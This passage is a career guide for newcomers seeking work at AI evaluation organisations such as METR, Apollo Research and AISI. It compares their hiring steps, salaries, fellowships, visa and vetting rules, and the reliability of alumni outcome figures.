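Newcomers can also get in through expertise in another field. In August 2026 METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist to join its investigations inside AI developers (METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*). Cyberforensics is the work of reconstructing what happened on a computer system, so someone who has spent years investigating hacks of banks may suit the job better than most AI researchers. In November 2026 AISI's cyber team was inviting security experts and software engineers of any seniority to register their interest (AISI's *Expression of Interest*).

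These are well-paid jobs, so newcomers probably face experienced competitors. METR offered about $286,000 to $503,000 a year for its August post, and Transluce offered $250,000 to $500,000. Most offers in AISI's cyber team fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Some posts also require more experience than a beginner has, such as the METR infrastructure job that required eight years' work with cloud systems.

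### From application to offer

METR's *Careers*, AISI's *Careers*, Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* and Apollo's hiring page set out the steps for applicants. METR often uses only some of its steps, and AISI adapts its steps to the role. A dash means the organisation doesn't mention payment.

| Organisation and date | Early steps | Later steps | Paid parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Code screen, take-home work tests | Technical and behavioural interviews, a trial in person of about two days | Work tests and trial, if the candidate's visa allows |
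| Apollo Research, October 2026 | Application, 30-minute call, take-home task of up to 2.5 hours | Three one-hour interviews, then an hour with leadership | — |
| AISI, technical roles, November 2026 | CV, short statement, one or two skills assessments | Two to four interviews, one of them with leadership | — |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Anonymised written answers, then a skills test of a couple of hours | Interview, two-week trial | Skills test and trial |

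Work tests help people without contacts because the employer sees what they can do on a set problem. But candidates usually have to pass a first screening before they can take one. Epoch AI reads applicants' anonymised answers before their CVs, which should help people whose CVs don't list a famous university or employer. Apollo starts with the CV and a few questions, so a public work sample matters more there.

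Candidates who complete Apollo Research's hiring process spend up to seven hours on the task and interviews. Apollo's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* says there are no general programming puzzles and suggests preparing by building agent evaluations in Inspect. This advice is unusually useful because candidates who follow it also end up with something to publish.

METR's general expression of interest is much less likely to lead to a job quickly. METR adds applicants to a list that it looks through occasionally, and may take a year to reply or never reply. It typically gives the people it picks one to three work tests, pays for any that should take over an hour, and would ideally follow them with a trial of one to four weeks. METR created the listing in January 2023, so the two-day trial on its careers page is probably a better guide to current practice. AISI's cyber team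 also keeps a list, and contacts people on it only if a suitable job comes up.

### Fellowships with mentors from evaluators

Fellowships give newcomers a few paid months, a project and a mentor who can later vouch for them. MATS, the largest of those described here, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. For summer 2026, MATS announced mentors from METR, Apollo, AISI, GovAI, Goodfire and the big developers.

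Some MATS projects involve tools that evaluators already use. In MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, two of Transluce's leaders offer projects on searching large collections of agent transcripts and on making the AI judges in Docent more robust. A fellow who does well on one of these projects shows Transluce that they can do its work.

GovAI's fellowships suit people interested in policy and in the terms of access. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a fully remote application process, with a written submission, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test and then an interview. *Winter Fellowship 2026* and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, also from GovAI, give the terms for London and Washington.

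Most of these programmes expect people to move. One exception was a governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The fellowship was remote apart from one week in Berkeley (Brewer and Barnett, *Announcing*, 2025).

| Programme | Time and place | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remote, depending on the mentor | $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing | Housing, meals and travel covered |
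| MATS, autumn 2026 | 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing | Housing, meals and travel covered; help with US exchange visas |
| GovAI, winter 2026 | Full-time in London | £11,000 | Travel support; three-month visas |
| GovAI, summer 2026 | 8 June to 28 August in Washington | $21,000 | Travel support; applicants need the right to work in the US |
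| MIRI, early 2026 | 8 weeks, mostly remote | $1,200 a week | Flights and housing for the week in Berkeley |

Applications for all these rounds have closed, but the terms give an idea of what to expect next time. MATS has moved to three rounds a year, so someone who misses a deadline or gets rejected doesn't have to wait long to apply again.

MATS fellows are likely to get an extension, but it isn't guaranteed. The autumn announcement offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month plus computing, and reports that over 80% of fellows receive one. MATS's *Summer 2026* instead reports that roughly 80% of *applicants* for an extension were successful. If a tenth of fellows didn't apply, that would be 72% of all fellows.

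Developers run fellowships too. Anthropic has taken more than 200 engineers and researchers as fellows since early 2025. Its staff mentor them, and over 65% have published work from their time there. One result was Petri, the alignment-testing program that AISI later extended. Former fellows who later assess Anthropic should disclose the connection, but it needn't rule them out. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the relevant expertise.

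A fellow isn't always a trainee. In 2026, Transluce advertised for a Governance & Policy Fellow at a salary of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, which suggests that it wanted someone already good at the job.

### Grants for work without a mentor

A grant makes more sense for someone who has a project and can manage it alone. The engineer who spent seven months improving Inspect started with a grant. His case suggests asking for a small amount first, since funding a stranger for a month is less risky than funding them for a year.

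AISI and philanthropic funders have also run calls for research proposals. These calls are open only at certain times, and some funders will pay only universities or registered organisations, so people working alone should check that they can apply before writing a proposal. Those who can't may be able to apply through a university researcher willing to host the project.

### Three ways in

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is an example of what someone can do in a fellowship. Its corresponding author, Jacob Charnock, did the work as a seasonal fellow at GovAI, with seven co-authors who included researchers at Harvard and Stanford.

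A newcomer working alone could have read the public documents that most of the paper relies on, but would have found it harder to get help with the argument from seven co-authors and comments on it from METR and Apollo. It is unclear whether the paper influenced Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms.

Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus of the MATS fellowship, now heads the evaluator Apollo Research and mentors for MATS. In an advertisement, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is well placed to know how Apollo began, but MATS chose a flattering quotation, and few fellows will start a company that tests OpenAI's models.

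The third path began with a small project rather than a fellowship. In an older version of its interest form, METR describes a person who filled in a similar form at another organisation, where METR's operations lead worked at the time. He gave that person a small project, it went well, and the person later became a leader at a prominent effective altruism organisation. This is weak evidence, because METR doesn't name anyone and told the story to encourage people to fill in the form. It is still believable, because a small project lets both sides find out whether they want to work together without a large commitment.

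### How much do the alumni figures show?

MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though in an earlier announcement it gave that figure only for people who had finished before 2025. The share who work for outside evaluators must be smaller, because the employers MATS listed included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as METR, Apollo and AISI.

Alumni surveys also miss many people. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, utilistrutil (2024) reports that 72 people from the first four rounds replied, 46% of the total. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either for an employer or independently. That implies at least 56 of about 157 alumni were in the field, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is presumably well inside that range, but people with good news are more likely to answer,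 which would make the 78% too high.

A later survey, with 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, had the same weakness. MATS acknowledges in its analysis that successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and that respondents are only giving their own opinion of what to credit to the programme.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't show what MATS caused, because MATS picks people who are already promising. Suppose 96 of 120 fellows (80%) end up in the field, but 70 of them would have got there anyway. The programme would then be responsible for 26 careers. Nobody knows the real number. A good way to estimate it would be to compare the people MATS only just accepted with those it only just rejected. That should have become easier in summer 2026, when MATS started reviewing applications centrally instead of leaving it to each group of mentors.

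Anthropic's publication figure has a similar problem, because the fellows might have published something that year without the fellowship, though probably not with the same mentors or models.

### What keeps people out

METR expects technical staff to work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week. Apollo has offices in London and San Francisco, and Transluce is in San Francisco. AISI lets people work from offices outside London, in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh and Salford, so it is the easiest of the four to work for if someone can't afford to live in London.

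**Visas** are less of an obstacle than one might expect. As a nonprofit, METR can usually sponsor an American H-1B work visa without going through the annual lottery. Apollo sponsors visas in Britain and the US. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its other jobs generally require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar.

AISI can sponsor a foreign engineer's visa but still be unable to give them work that requires security clearance. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs vetting, but the cyber team strongly prefers people who are eligible for the lowest level.

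The months a person spends learning Inspect and building something worth showing are unpaid, although METR pays for its tests. Fellowships pay, but most are full-time, so people with jobs may have to resign for a three-month post. GovAI's £11,000 is equivalent to about £44,000 a year if it covers three months. That is a reasonable income for a recent graduate, but it is a large pay cut for an experienced engineer and hard to live on for anyone supporting children.

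Personal networks can help candidates get hired. In December 2025 METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate (METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*). This favours people whose friends already follow AI safety, although referred candidates presumably still have to pass the work tests. AISI has hired some specialists under exceptions to the normal civil service rules (Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). The exceptions helped AISI compete for scarce experts, but they may also mean that some posts never reach a public job board.

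### Where to start without contacts

1. **Rule out the impossible jobs.** Check location, visa and clearance rules first. For someone who moved to Britain last year, Apollo's London office is probably a better target than an AISI post that needs vetting.
2. **Finish one small piece of work that others can check.** This could be an agent evaluation in Inspect, which Apollo recommends as preparation, or a reanalysis of METR's data. Publish the code and explain what else could account for the result, as METR asked of its applicants.
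3. **Show it to someone who works on the same problem.** Staff at METR and Apollo commented on Charnock's paper, and METR's researchers have answered critics they didn't know. A short message with one specific question is easier to answer than a request for career advice.
4. **Apply for fellowships and jobs at the same time.** MATS recruits three times a year, and GovAI, METR and Epoch AI pay for their work tests, so a rejection after that stage at least comes with some money. Researchers who can't move should look for remote places like those at MIRI and with some MATS mentors.
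5. **Fill in the interest forms, but don't wait for a reply.** METR may take a year to get in touch. An offer to do a small, well-defined project gives it more to respond to than a general wish to help.
6. **Keep a source of income until funding is certain.** After a rejection, add something new to the public work and try again. Apollo accepts new applications after six months, or sooner if the candidate's skills or experience have changed materially.
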